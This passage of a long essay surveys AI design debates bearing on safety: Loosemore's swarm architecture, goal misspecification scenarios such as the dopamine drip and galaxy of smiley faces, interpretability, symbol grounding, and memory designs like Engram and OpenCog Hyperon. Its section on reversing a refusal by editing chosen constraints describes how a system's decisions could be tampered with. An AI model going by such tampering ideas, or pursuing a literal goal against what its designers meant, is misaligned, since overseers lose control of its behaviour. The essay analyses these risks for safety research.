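Richard Loosemore applied the connectionist argument to goals. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he criticised several well-known predictions of disaster. The paper is named after one in which people tell a superintelligent machine to make humans happy, and it forces everyone onto a dopamine drip. In another, from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a machine that has learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

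Loosemore argued that these predictions made sense only for a design he called Canonical Logical AI. Its basic units of knowledge each stand for something in the world. Logical machinery joins them into propositions, gives each proposition a degree of truth and derives new ones. The design rules out units whose inner workings make their combinations unpredictable. It also rules out representing anything in the world only by a cluster of units that mean nothing individually. Goals are also propositions, which the system breaks into subgoals. It chooses actions by calculating expected utility, a number for how desirable the likely results are.

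His alternative was Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. Its units may have no clear individual meaning and probably have active inner workings. The system thinks by letting many units adjust until they satisfy as many of the weak constraints between them as possible. Its motivation works the same way, so a great deal of context affects every decision, and the design relies much less on what he called "single-point-of-failure encoding of goals and motivation".

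In 2015 Loosemore expanded the paper into an essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, where he acknowledged that nobody had built a complete swarm system. But he said that the world's roughly seven billion human beings were natural examples, and that no logical system had general intelligence. In the discussion below the essay, he also cited the 1981 reading model, which he thought had outperformed every program that recognised words by explicit procedures.

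His proposal is attractive because good goals are hard to write. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviews arguments that human values are too complex to capture precisely in a machine's goals. For example, a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains so that they want only what is easiest to provide. The paper lists human-like architectures among the most promising long-term approaches. But a design can resemble the human mind without copying human values, and people's own weak constraints sometimes lead them to do terrible things.

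### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

According to Loosemore, the disaster stories also assume that a logical AI never doubts its conclusions. He called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Such an AI may attach a probability to a conclusion, but it won't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, even when its designers say so.

A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can fail. Many abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, new information overturns old beliefs, and probabilities can be wrong. Changes to the reasoning program can have unexpected effects, and time limits force the machine to cut searches short. Loosemore saw a contradiction between knowing this and acting as if every conclusion were correct. He expected the machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm system.

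Yudkowsky had considered adding code that checks the machine's goals against what its programmers say they want. He thought this an extremely good idea but not sufficient. A machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult people before acting would rewire them before asking, and accused Yudkowsky of quietly ranking efficiency above every other goal. A rule to ask first would block that plan, but people would still have to define what counts as asking and as an honest answer.

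### How many changes it takes to reverse a decision

Loosemore was mainly concerned with design errors and machines that take instructions too literally, not with deliberate tampering. He argued that in a system of many interacting parts, no single part can take control of the whole system's behaviour. Extending this argument to tampering is an inference from his work.

Suppose a system decides whether to carry out an act by weighing 1,000 equally strong constraints, of which 700 favour refusing and 300 favour going ahead. Reversing one of the 700 only reduces the margin for refusal from 400 to 398, so someone would have to reverse 201 of them to change the decision. If a single explicit rule forbade the act instead, reversing that rule would be enough.

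| Change | For refusing | For acting | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| Reverse 1 chosen constraint | 699 | 301 | 398 |
| Reverse 201 at random (average result) | about 620 | about 380 | about 239 |
| Reverse 201 chosen constraints | 499 | 501 | −2 |

The last two rows show how far damage tolerance and edit resistance can differ. After 201 random faults the system still refuses by a comfortable margin, but 201 chosen changes reverse its decision. An informed editor could also pick an act on which the system is nearly undecided. If the constraints split 510 to 490, reversing 11 would change the decision.

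All of this assumes that no single cause moves many constraints together. Loosemore relied on the same assumption when he told a critic that a disastrous decision would require perhaps thousands of constraints to fail simultaneously and independently. He compared such a system to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict precisely although each molecule moves randomly. But another commenter doubted that errors in the constraints would be independent, and a third pointed out that damage to one small part of the brain can change a person's behaviour dramatically. Alcohol is a more familiar example, since it shifts many judgments at once.

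The constraints in a trained network are likely to have causes of failure in common. They all come from the same training, so a gap in the training data can affect hundreds of them. Many of the constraints against harming people may depend on the same few units that recognise a person, and disabling those units would weaken all of these constraints together. The final count is also a weak point, because someone who reversed the step that compares 700 with 300 would reverse the decision without changing any of the constraints.

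Distributed storage can make this problem worse. In the four-weight memory described earlier, every fact depends on every weight, so the facts are not independent. The 1,000 constraints are more like separate votes than a distributed memory, and a designer could build the same kind of system from 1,000 readable rules that vote. Having many independent reasons protects the decision, whether or not people can read them. Finding out how much distributed storage protects real networks requires measurement.

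The same protection also hinders the system's owners. If the 700 constraints are the mistaken ones, the owners, too, have to reverse 201 of them.

### Knowing what people meant, and caring about it

Loosemore's critics, whose slogan is that the genie knows but doesn't care, rejected the idea that the dopamine machine must think itself infallible. It could understand that its designers regard the plan as a terrible mistake and update all its beliefs accordingly. But if its goal is to maximise a certain measure of happiness, the designers' disappointment gives it no reason to stop.

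One commenter compared the machine to human beings, who have worked out what evolution "designed" them for but pursue what they want instead. People also can't leave the finished superintelligence to work out the right goal, because they have to write the first version of that goal while the machine is still fairly stupid. The machine will adopt their real intentions later only if the first version correctly directs it to.

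Loosemore replied with the example of a gardening robot that sets out to pick strawberries and concludes that it should use a flamethrower. It knows that this will turn the strawberries to charcoal, and the people in the kitchen are protesting. If it goes ahead anyway, he argued, it is treating its planner as infallible, whatever else it believes. He also asked why a machine would ignore overwhelming evidence only about happiness, since one that made such mistakes all the time would never become capable enough to be dangerous.

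The strawberry example is weaker than it looks. A competent planner would reject the flamethrower because charcoal fails to satisfy almost any version of the goal, but the dopamine drip may completely satisfy the written goal and violate only what people meant by it. A machine could therefore plan well in every field and still choose the drip, so the critics' scenario is not contradictory.

Loosemore's claim that the outcome depends on the design was better supported. As one commenter observed, the critics assumed a separate goal system that the machine's growing knowledge doesn't change, whereas Loosemore assumed a single system in which everything influences everything else. A better understanding of happiness can improve the machine's goals if that understanding also motivates it, but not if the goal is a separate formula. Using one mechanism for understanding and motivation still doesn't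 guarantee good motives, since the constraints have to give weight to what people want. A neural network can also learn a faulty idea of happiness, as one does in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example.

### What neural networks have settled since 2015

Loosemore predicted that purely logical designs would never produce general intelligence, and so far the evidence supports him. The most broadly capable systems today are trained neural networks, and no hand-written logical system is nearly as capable. They also handle vague language well. A language model asked how to make a grandmother happy will suggest visiting her rather than giving her a dopamine drip. This counts against the idea that a machine must take words literally, but it doesn't refute the critics, who expected a superintelligent machine to understand what people meant.

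Good behaviour in everyday use also doesn't prove that the model's understanding guides its actions. We would expect good behaviour if it did, but Yudkowsky's hypothetical smiley-face machine would work well during development too, and fail only after it became more intelligent than its programmers.

Today's language models are not swarm systems in Loosemore's sense either. A standard model passes text through a fixed series of layers instead of adjusting its units until their states are mutually consistent. Loosemore also wanted a system that worked without explicit utility calculations, whereas developers train language models by minimising a numerical error or maximising a numerical reward. The finished model may have no single line of code that specifies its goal, but the reward formula is a short piece of code, and changing it before training can shift a great many weights towards the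 same new goal.

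## The case that symbols are no easier to read, and what gives either form its meaning

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that symbolic models look readable only because their authors gave the parts familiar names. This challenges a view that supporters of explicit and distributed storage mostly share, that people can read symbols but can't read weights.

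### The relabelling test

Wentworth's example is a causal network of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized. The season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

A program can reason about this using a few probabilities. Suppose that on a summer day rain has a probability of 0.2, the sprinkler runs with a probability of 0.5, independently of the rain, and nothing else wets the sidewalk. The probability that the sidewalk is wet is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If someone sees a wet sidewalk, the probability of rain rises to 0.2 / 0.6, or one in three. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, it falls back to 0.2, because the sprinkler already explains the water.

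The names play no part in this calculation. Wentworth points out that the same network could describe how well somebody sleeps, or have random strings for labels:

| Sidewalk | Sleep | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Season | N1 |
| Rain | Hot bedroom | N2 |
| Sprinkler on | No exercise | N3 |
| Wet sidewalk | Bad night | N4 |
| Slippery sidewalk | Unproductive day | N5 |

A program would give the same answers for all three columns. N2 has a probability of 1/3 given N4, and 1/5 given both N4 and N3. But nobody who saw only the last column could tell whether the model was about weather, sleep or something else.

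Wentworth accepts the objection that a causal network only has to work out consequences, and that connecting its variables to the world is a separate task, but argues that interpretability is about making that connection. Researchers who find a unit in a neural network that responds only to trees have succeeded, because they know what the unit stands for. To do the same for a symbolic model, they would have to cover up the labels and work out which node stands for trees. Wentworth thinks they are no better at this than at interpreting neural networks, and even considers the success of neural networks somewhat lucky, because their unlabelled units at least don't give anyone a false sense of understanding.

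The point goes back to Drew McDermott's "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), which criticised programmers for giving their programs and data structures names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his advice to call a program's main loop G0034 instead, and then try to convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. He applied the same test to stored facts. The entry IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) seems to express some psychology, but renaming one symbol gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott found much more dubious. In *Truly Part of You* (2007), Yudkowsky renames everything and gets G1071(G1072, G1073), which could just as well be about hamburgers.

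People use wishful mnemonics for neural networks too. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* lists "learning" among them, as well as a statement by the head of DeepMind about the "goal" of the Go program AlphaGo. GOAL is the most worrying of these names for anyone who wants a machine's goals to be legible. A variable named GOAL may hold a readable sentence, but this doesn't prove that the system acts on it.

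Pharmacists need meaningful names to spot mistakes in the hospital knowledge base described earlier. With random labels, the false statement "azithromycin is a penicillin" would become "G12 is a G7", and no pharmacist could tell it was wrong. People could still trace the program's conclusions and prove limits on what it prescribes. Relabelling hides only what the parts stand for, so Wentworth's title is true only if interpretability means knowing what they stand for.

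Labels in a hand-written store are also better evidence than the test suggests. The people who typed in the drug list used the word "azithromycin" for the same drug that doctors mean when they use the word in a question to the program. This shared usage connects the label to the drug, even though the program's arithmetic or logic ignores it. But this applies only to statements that people write. Nobody names the nodes of a model that a machine learns for itself, and a general intelligence would have to learn most of what it knows.

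### Blaming the matrices or blaming the world

Yudkowsky and others have often blamed the opacity of language models on "giant inscrutable matrices", the grids of numbers that hold the weights, and suggested looking for a more readable alternative. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the blogger 1a3orn, argues that one probably doesn't exist, because the opacity has little to do with matrices.

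Networks trained on images develop detectors for lines, then for curves, then for eyes and faces. Text covers much more than images do, since people write about things that exist, used to exist, might exist or could not exist. 1a3orn therefore expects that any learned model able to predict text as well as a transformer would be very hard to read at first, whatever it is built from. Among networks of simple units, 1a3orn considers matrices the easiest kind to study. Brain cells, by contrast, do not fire in step, and measuring the strength of even one connection between them can be a large task.

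To show that inscrutability lies in the observer, 1a3orn imagines an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of understanding Tycho Brahe's huge tables of planetary positions. Kepler soon derived his laws from those tables. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. The tables could be reduced to a few short laws because the planets follow those laws, but a general system also knows unrelated facts, and nobody can derive the usual colour of tires from the rules of chess. Short laws may explain part of what such a system knows, but a great deal will remain a long list.

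In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth considers the dream of an elegant, carefully commented program for general intelligence that people could understand completely. He thinks a fairly short program could achieve general intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He describes the essay as intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support.

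Part of that support is a theorem Shane Legg published in 2006 about programs that predict the next digit of a sequence. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be roughly that complex itself.

The proof starts with any predictor of binary digits and builds a sequence by always choosing the digit that the predictor does not predict. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always expects the last digit to repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor gets every digit wrong, yet the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and outputting the opposite digit. A predictor that succeeds on all sequences up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of roughly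 n or more.

This fits what happens with language models, where a short training program produces the very complex model that people actually use.

Wyeth also mentions Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, another is much faster on almost all inputs. The faster programs in the proof, a commenter explained, replace long calculations with tables of stored answers, so here too better performance means a bulkier program.

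Something long can still be readable, however, as an encyclopaedia is. Legg's theorem also applies to predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to the limit, while a real machine needs to predict only the sequences that the world produces.

Wyeth uses compression to connect a description's length to its illegibility. Any pattern in a description offers a way to shorten it, so a description that nobody can shorten looks like random digits. If understanding is a form of compression, a machine that understood everything deeply would look like noise from the outside. But this holds only if the machine has removed all its redundancy. A designer could leave in some redundancy, like that in written English, but the machine would then be larger and slower.

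Wyeth concludes that short code does little for safety once the system has rewritten itself. Safety depends on what the system optimises, and short code may not make this any easier to find out. Language model training already optimises a known formula, but the trained model may still optimise something else. Wyeth does expect a better theory of intelligence to help people choose a safer objective. One commenter added that a well-understood design could rule out particular failures, though safety requires ruling out all of them.

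### How many parts have no name

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, thought Wentworth's point was true and important but his title was too strong. Suppose a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000. The probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they instead need a trillion and a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but people can't interpret either model. Byrnes would have preferred a title like "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

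A commenter on Wyeth's essay explained why a general system is likely to end up with the larger numbers. If programmers type in every fact, such as that tires are usually black, the program becomes extremely complicated because the world is. The Cyc project tried to do this. Otherwise, they must write a program that learns the facts. That program may be short and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, which is itself large and hard to read.

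Some researchers in probabilistic programming are more hopeful. Their systems learn by searching for a program that could have generated the data. One of them replied to Wentworth that a model with uninformative names can still have a structure that people can follow. A well-known system from 2015 learned to produce handwritten characters by combining pen strokes. Its designers built the possible programs from strokes and ways of joining them, so a person could follow a learned program whatever its variables were called. Language models can also suggest names for the variables. The same researcher pointed out that people use large symbolic models of parts of the world, such as game engines and epidemic simulators, even though no single person understands all of their code.

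Byrnes accepted the handwriting example but doubted that it would scale. People wrote the game engines and simulators by hand, but a learned model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than the handwriting system, and it is hard to see how anyone could name in English a physicist's hunch about which method to try next. He also compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to one made of five million lines of code with a million nonsense variable names. He thought the code would be only slightly less inscrutable.

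Others have hoped for a learning program that stores each concept in a known format and uses it in a known way, so that people could navigate even a billion concepts. This would help people find a concept, but they couldn't tell from the format whether the machine's concept of harm matches ours. Byrnes argues that it is vital to safety that a machine advise people rather than manipulate them, and that nobody will learn how to ensure this by studying whether the machine stores its knowledge in a graph or a network.

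The size of the store therefore matters more than Wentworth's title implies, and the form of storage matters less than supporters of explicit statements tend to assume. Both sides also assume that an unlabelled node can stand for something, such as rain or harm, which would require something other than a label to give the node its meaning.

### From the dictionary to the world

Grounding is whatever connects an internal symbol or vector to the thing it is about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the classic difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). A symbol system's rules depend only on the symbols' shapes, not their meanings, yet people can interpret the whole system consistently as being about something. Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself instead of depending on the meanings in people's heads.

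Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A learner who looks up one unfamiliar string of characters finds more unfamiliar strings, looks those up, and never learns what any of them means. An adult might eventually succeed, as scholars sometimes decipher lost scripts, but scholars already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought the task would be impossible for someone with no first language, which is the position of a purely symbolic mind.

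The comparison with lost scripts also shows a limit of the relabelling test. Five nodes with random labels could be about almost anything, but ten million statements contain far more structure. Unlike the program, which has only the statements, a person who knows the world could probably use this structure to recover many of the names, for instance by looking for a symbol with the same pattern of links as Paris.

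A common reply to Harnad was that symbols get their meaning from connecting the system to the world in the right way, for example through a camera. Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining the mind. He proposed a hybrid system, in which sensory images of horses let the system compare one horse with another, and learned detectors pick out the features that distinguish horses from everything else. The word "horse" becomes the name for whatever sets off the detector. The system can then build new symbols from grounded ones. If it has detectors for horses and for stripes, and someone tells it that a zebra is a striped horse, it could recognise a zebra at first sight. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the detectors.

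Johnston and Williams, in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*, turned the philosophical question into a practical one. A security agency's knowledge base may contain the symbol nuclear_weapon, but to the program it is no more meaningful than waffle_blah. They asked whether such a program could work out, without being given the answer, how a nuclear weapon differs from a dirty bomb, or which letter an upside-down M resembles. They sorted systems into six classes by how far people can assign meanings to their parts. The classes range from the strictest, where every symbol must have exactly one meaning, as in most databases, to the loosest, which has no such requirement and so leaves room for distributed representations.

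Johnston and Williams used these classes to write as a formula Harnad's thesis that no system whose representations all have an interpretation can solve the problems he would count as showing intelligence. If this were proved, no system could have both readable storage and general intelligence. But Johnston and Williams aimed only to state the thesis precisely, and neither they nor Harnad proved it.

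### The octopus, and five kinds of grounding

Language models seem to face the dictionary problem too, because most of their training consists of predicting text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may look sensible, but Bender and Koller argued that it doesn't know what they mean, because it has never seen a coconut or any other object the islanders discuss.

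They expected this ignorance to show: if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would have nothing useful to offer. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) observe that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the islanders may never notice the switch. Even then, the messages seem to have meaning only for the islanders. Mollo and Millière call the corresponding puzzle about neural networks the vector grounding problem, because networks calculate with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols.

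They then separate five things that researchers have meant by "grounding":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a knowledge base |

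Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another without explaining how any representation refers to the world. On their view, letting a language model look things up in a knowledge base may give it correct facts that are easy to check, but it doesn't give the model's words any meaning that the entries themselves lack.

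Mollo and Millière reject Harnad's hybrid for the same reason, since it connects symbols to sensory images. This is a little unfair to Harnad, who wrote that the images and detectors have a purely causal connection to objects, built up through the system's history of dealing with those objects. Their own solution also relies on causes and history.

They also claim, more surprisingly, that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to continue the recordings. Its representation of "football" would have rich links to sights, sounds and kicking movements. But like a language model, the network would learn only from records of other people's contact with the world, without any contact of its own.

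### A board that the network never saw

Text carries much information about how the world is arranged. Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave language models a few examples of colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for them, then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that its representations of colour words are arranged roughly like the colours themselves.

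Kenneth Li and colleagues ran a more detailed test in 2022 with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. They trained a small transformer on about 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, without the rules or any picture of a board. After training, the network's top-ranked next move was illegal about 0.01% of the time, compared with about 93% before training.

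The group then trained probes, small separate networks that predict from the transformer's activations whether a square is black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. Probes on an untrained transformer were wrong about 26% of the time, so the information came mainly from training the transformer rather than from training the probes. To test whether the transformer used this information, the group altered its activations until the probes indicated a different board. The transformer then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the new board. Measured against that board, it made about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 without the change.

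Simpler probes, which only add up the activations with different weights, had failed on more than 20% of squares. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the transformer represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, the simple probes were almost always right. The representation had looked complicated only because researchers had used the wrong labels. Labels can therefore also make a readable system look opaque, which is the reverse of Wentworth's point.

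A 2025 paper by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, limits what such results can show. They gave trained networks a little further training on a related task to see what carried over. One network predicted planetary orbits very accurately, but when they trained it to predict forces, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formulas that best fitted those answers made no physical sense. When networks trained on Othello had to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong one with the same legal moves. A network may thus keep only the distinctions that its original task required, so someone who labels its representation "the board" could be right about every legal move but wrong about many of the discs.

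Even a perfect match of structure would not settle what a representation is about. The sidewalk network matches the weather and a bad night's sleep equally well. Mollo and Millière therefore add two conditions from philosophical theories of mental content. First, the representation must carry information about the thing through a causal link, as smoke does about fire, and the system must use that information. Second, a history of learning or selection must have given the representation a job, so that it can fail at it. Smoke has no such job, so smoke without fire is not an error. But certain brain cells evolved to detect edges, so it is an error if one fires when there is no edge.

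According to Mollo and Millière, language models meet the causal condition indirectly, by learning from what people wrote about things they had seen. Most people learn about enriched uranium in the same indirect way. The condition about history is harder to meet, because predicting the next word is a task within language. But developers also train models on human ratings, and raters reward true statements. Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the model the function of describing the world correctly, so a false answer is a failure of representation.

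That is the weakest step in the argument, because raters can only reward what they believe to be true. If they share a mistake, the training rewards it. The argument is stronger for models that run experiments or programs and learn from the results, because the results can show that a model is wrong without a person having to judge it. A critic in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also asks what use reference is if it is not evidence of understanding. Mollo and Millière take no position on that question.

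### Getting a deleted belief back

A link to the world can be used to restore a belief that somebody has deleted or changed. Yudkowsky recommends asking of any belief, "How would I regenerate this knowledge if it were deleted from my mind?" He imagines an arithmetic program that contains only recorded answers, such as "seven plus six is thirteen". If someone deletes that entry, the program can't recover it until a person types it in again, but a program that can add could work out the answer without the entry.

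Deeper deletions make the test harder. Yudkowsky thinks he could reconstruct a proof of Pythagoras's theorem if he lost every proof he knew. If he also lost the theorem, he thinks he could still work out the longest side of a right triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4. He is much less sure that he could reinvent the idea of mathematical proof. A lost belief is easier to recover when more of what produced it remains.

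The same applies to the hospital's drug list. If the program stores only the bare entry "azithromycin is a penicillin", the error remains until a pharmacist notices it. If the program also has a chemical database and a rule that every penicillin contains a particular ring structure, it can check the entry, find that azithromycin lacks the ring, and report a conflict. If someone deletes the correct entry for another drug, the program can derive it again. Checking entries helps reveal tampering, and deriving them again makes them harder to delete permanently.

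All of this knowledge is explicit, so the protection doesn't come from distributed storage. Distributed storage doesn't provide it automatically either. A fact subtracted from the four-weight memory described earlier never comes back by itself. A language model with fixed weights may be able to infer a missing fact from others it still holds, or look it up if it has a search tool, but this doesn't restore its weights. In either form, the system needs access to evidence and a procedure for revising its beliefs.

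That access has drawbacks. Someone who controls the chemical database can make the program regenerate a false belief every time someone corrects it. A system that can work out what is missing may also restore knowledge that its owners deliberately deleted, such as a patient's private details.

Goals are harder to recover than beliefs. The delivery robot described earlier can correct a wrong map when it comes to a street that isn't there. But if someone has changed its destination, nothing it encounters on the way will contradict the new one, because a destination is neither true nor false. It can discover the change only if it can check what its owners wanted, such as by consulting the original order or asking them.

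## The case for combining the two forms

Trained networks cover much more than hand-written systems, so most people who still want knowledge they can read and correct propose adding explicit parts to a network instead of replacing it. They disagree about how to do this. Some would keep a structured store outside the network, and others would put learned and explicit knowledge in a single graph. A third group would have the network generate answers that a small explicit program can reject.

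### Graphs made of vectors

In 2021 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed quasilinguistic (language-like) neural representations, and in 2022 he discussed their use for AI safety. They use vectors in place of words and a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, in place of grammar. A vector can capture things that are hard to put into words, such as exactly how one face differs from another. Machines would learn these representations through training, so people would not have to design them.

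Drexler expected such stores for several reasons. Language models had memorised telephone numbers and the first 824 digits of pi, and he found it implausible that adjusting a trillion weights was the best way to store such details. A network could keep common sense and frequently used skills in its weights and look up the rest. Machines could also share a store, add to it, compare overlapping entries and correct conflicting ones.

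Vectors also allow looser reasoning than symbols do. An ordinary rule applies only if two symbols are the same, but a program can measure how similar two vectors are. Here is an invented example with vectors of two numbers, where similarity is the dot product:

| Drug | Vector | Similarity to penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Amoxicillin | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 |
| Azithromycin | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |

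Suppose a penicillin warning applies to every drug whose similarity to penicillin is at least 0.9. It covers amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, even if nobody has entered that fact, and it leaves out azithromycin. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would repeat the hospital's earlier mistake and treat azithromycin as a penicillin. This time the pharmacist could not fix this by deleting a false sentence, because the error would be in the threshold.

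Drexler expected people to find such a store easier to interpret than ordinary weights, because training should tend to give separate nodes and groups of nodes separate meanings. People could translate entries that stay close to ordinary language, with some loss. Other entries might need a diagram or a rough explanation. In the worst case he thought plausible, people could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules but could not understand most of its content, so they could find and delete it but not check it.

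He also expected separate entries to make correction practical, much like editing a list of statements. If many machines relied on one store, a single correction could reach all of them, whatever each had experienced or been rewarded for. The store could include a model of human values built from sources such as history, fiction and court records, and machines would consult this model when choosing what to do.

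All this depends on training producing separable entries, which Drexler predicted but had not measured. He also noted that a network could absorb parts of the store into its weights for everyday use. Correcting the store would then leave the absorbed copy unchanged until somebody retrained the network.

### Looking facts up

Retrieval systems already keep ordinary text outside the network. They split documents into passages and calculate a vector for each one. To answer a question, they calculate its vector, find the passages with the most similar vectors and add their text to the network's input. DeepMind's retrieval system RETRO had one twenty-fifth as many parameters as GPT-3 but performed about as well. People can read the passages and update the system by replacing a document, but anyone else with write access to the documents can tamper with the system in the same way.

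Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe a different kind of lookup, developed at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Their module, Engram, is a large table of learned vectors inside the model. An ordinary transformer spends several layers recognising a familiar name. In one example they reproduce, the first layers to process "Diana, Princess of Wales" represent only the country of Wales, later ones represent a royal title, and Diana herself appears at the sixth layer. Engram fetches a stored vector for a familiar phrase in one step:

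1. It takes the latest two tokens (words or pieces of words) and the latest three, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed formula converts each of these short sequences into eight row numbers, and the program fetches those rows from the table.
3. The network compares the fetched vector with its current activations and calculates a gate, α, between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the fetched information by the gate and, after some light processing, adds the result to its activations.

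The gate is α = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x measures how well the fetched vector fits the context. The gate is about 0.95 when x is 3 and about 0.05 when x is −3. The words "Milky Way" always fetch the same rows, but the gate lets the network block most of their content if the text is about the chocolate bar.

To measure the effect, Cheng and colleagues trained two 26.7-billion-parameter models on the same text, with the same number of parameters active for each token. One model used 5.7 billion of its parameters for the table, while the other used that many for additional "experts", sub-networks that a model activates selectively.

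| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The last row shows results after both models had further training on long texts. The lookup table improved reasoning more than knowledge, which is surprising for a memory, and PopQA scores hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues explain that lookup frees the early layers for other work. The fifth layer of the model with the lookup table was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the model without it.

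A table cannot replace the rest of the network, however. In smaller experiments, models performed best when the table held 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive at any given moment, and worse when it held most of them. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory made a model with 8 billion parameters run only 2.8% slower.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in a trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its score on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They concluded that the table was the main store of the model's factual knowledge. Some of the loss may come from the disruption of running without the table for the first time, but that should have lowered reading comprehension more than it did.

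A learned lookup table makes facts easier to locate but doesn't make them readable. An engineer can calculate which rows a phrase uses, but the rows contain learned numbers, and unrelated phrases can share a row. Some gates open at recognisable phrases such as "Alexander the Great", while others follow no pattern that Cheng and colleagues could interpret. People can read what a system has looked up only if it retrieves ordinary text.

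### One graph for everything

An outside store leaves its contents separate from the knowledge in the network. Ben Goertzel describes a design without that separation in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026). He and his colleagues have spent several years building OpenCog Hyperon, in which neural networks, logical reasoning and other methods work on one shared body of knowledge.

That body of knowledge, the AtomSpace, is a metagraph. In an ordinary graph, links join nodes, but in a metagraph they can also join other links. Hyperon can therefore store information about a statement, such as who made it or how far to trust it. Programs are entries in the same store. A typical rule pairs a pattern to look for with a new entry to produce, like the earlier rule that puts Oslo in Europe. Because rules are also entries, one rule can rewrite another, so the system can change its reasoning methods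 as well as its knowledge. Goertzel says he designed the goal system to preserve its goals through such changes.

Several methods share the store. One evolves small programs by varying them and keeping the best, and another directs attention to the entries that seem most important at the moment. A third, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), handles uncertain reasoning and gives each statement a strength, which is roughly a probability, and a confidence, which reflects the amount of evidence.

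Suppose PLN has to estimate how many of a clinic's patients have had a vaccine. It knows that 90% of them live in the nearby town and that 80% of the town's residents have had it. It also knows that the town contains half the region's population and that 60% of the region has had the vaccine. The rate outside the town must then be (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.4. PLN's standard formula for such a chain combines the two groups:

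0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

The estimate assumes that the clinic's patients are typical of the places where they live. If they aren't, the answer is wrong, but a person can see which assumption to question.

Goertzel reports that Hyperon's software can now run all these methods on networks of powerful machines. He also reports that his team's OmegaClaw agents have revised their own code and architecture after reflection and conversations with people. He gives no measurements in the essay, and says only that he expects better performance than the leading language models soon. His reports are evidence that the design runs, but not that it is as capable as a large trained network.

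### The argument for an open, decentralised system

Goertzel's safety argument concerns what he calls acatastrophe, which requires that an AI never do people catastrophic harm, but not that it share all human values. He wrote the essay in response to Anthropic, which wanted the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, and OpenAI, which wanted the United States to lead it while defences grew faster than means of attack.

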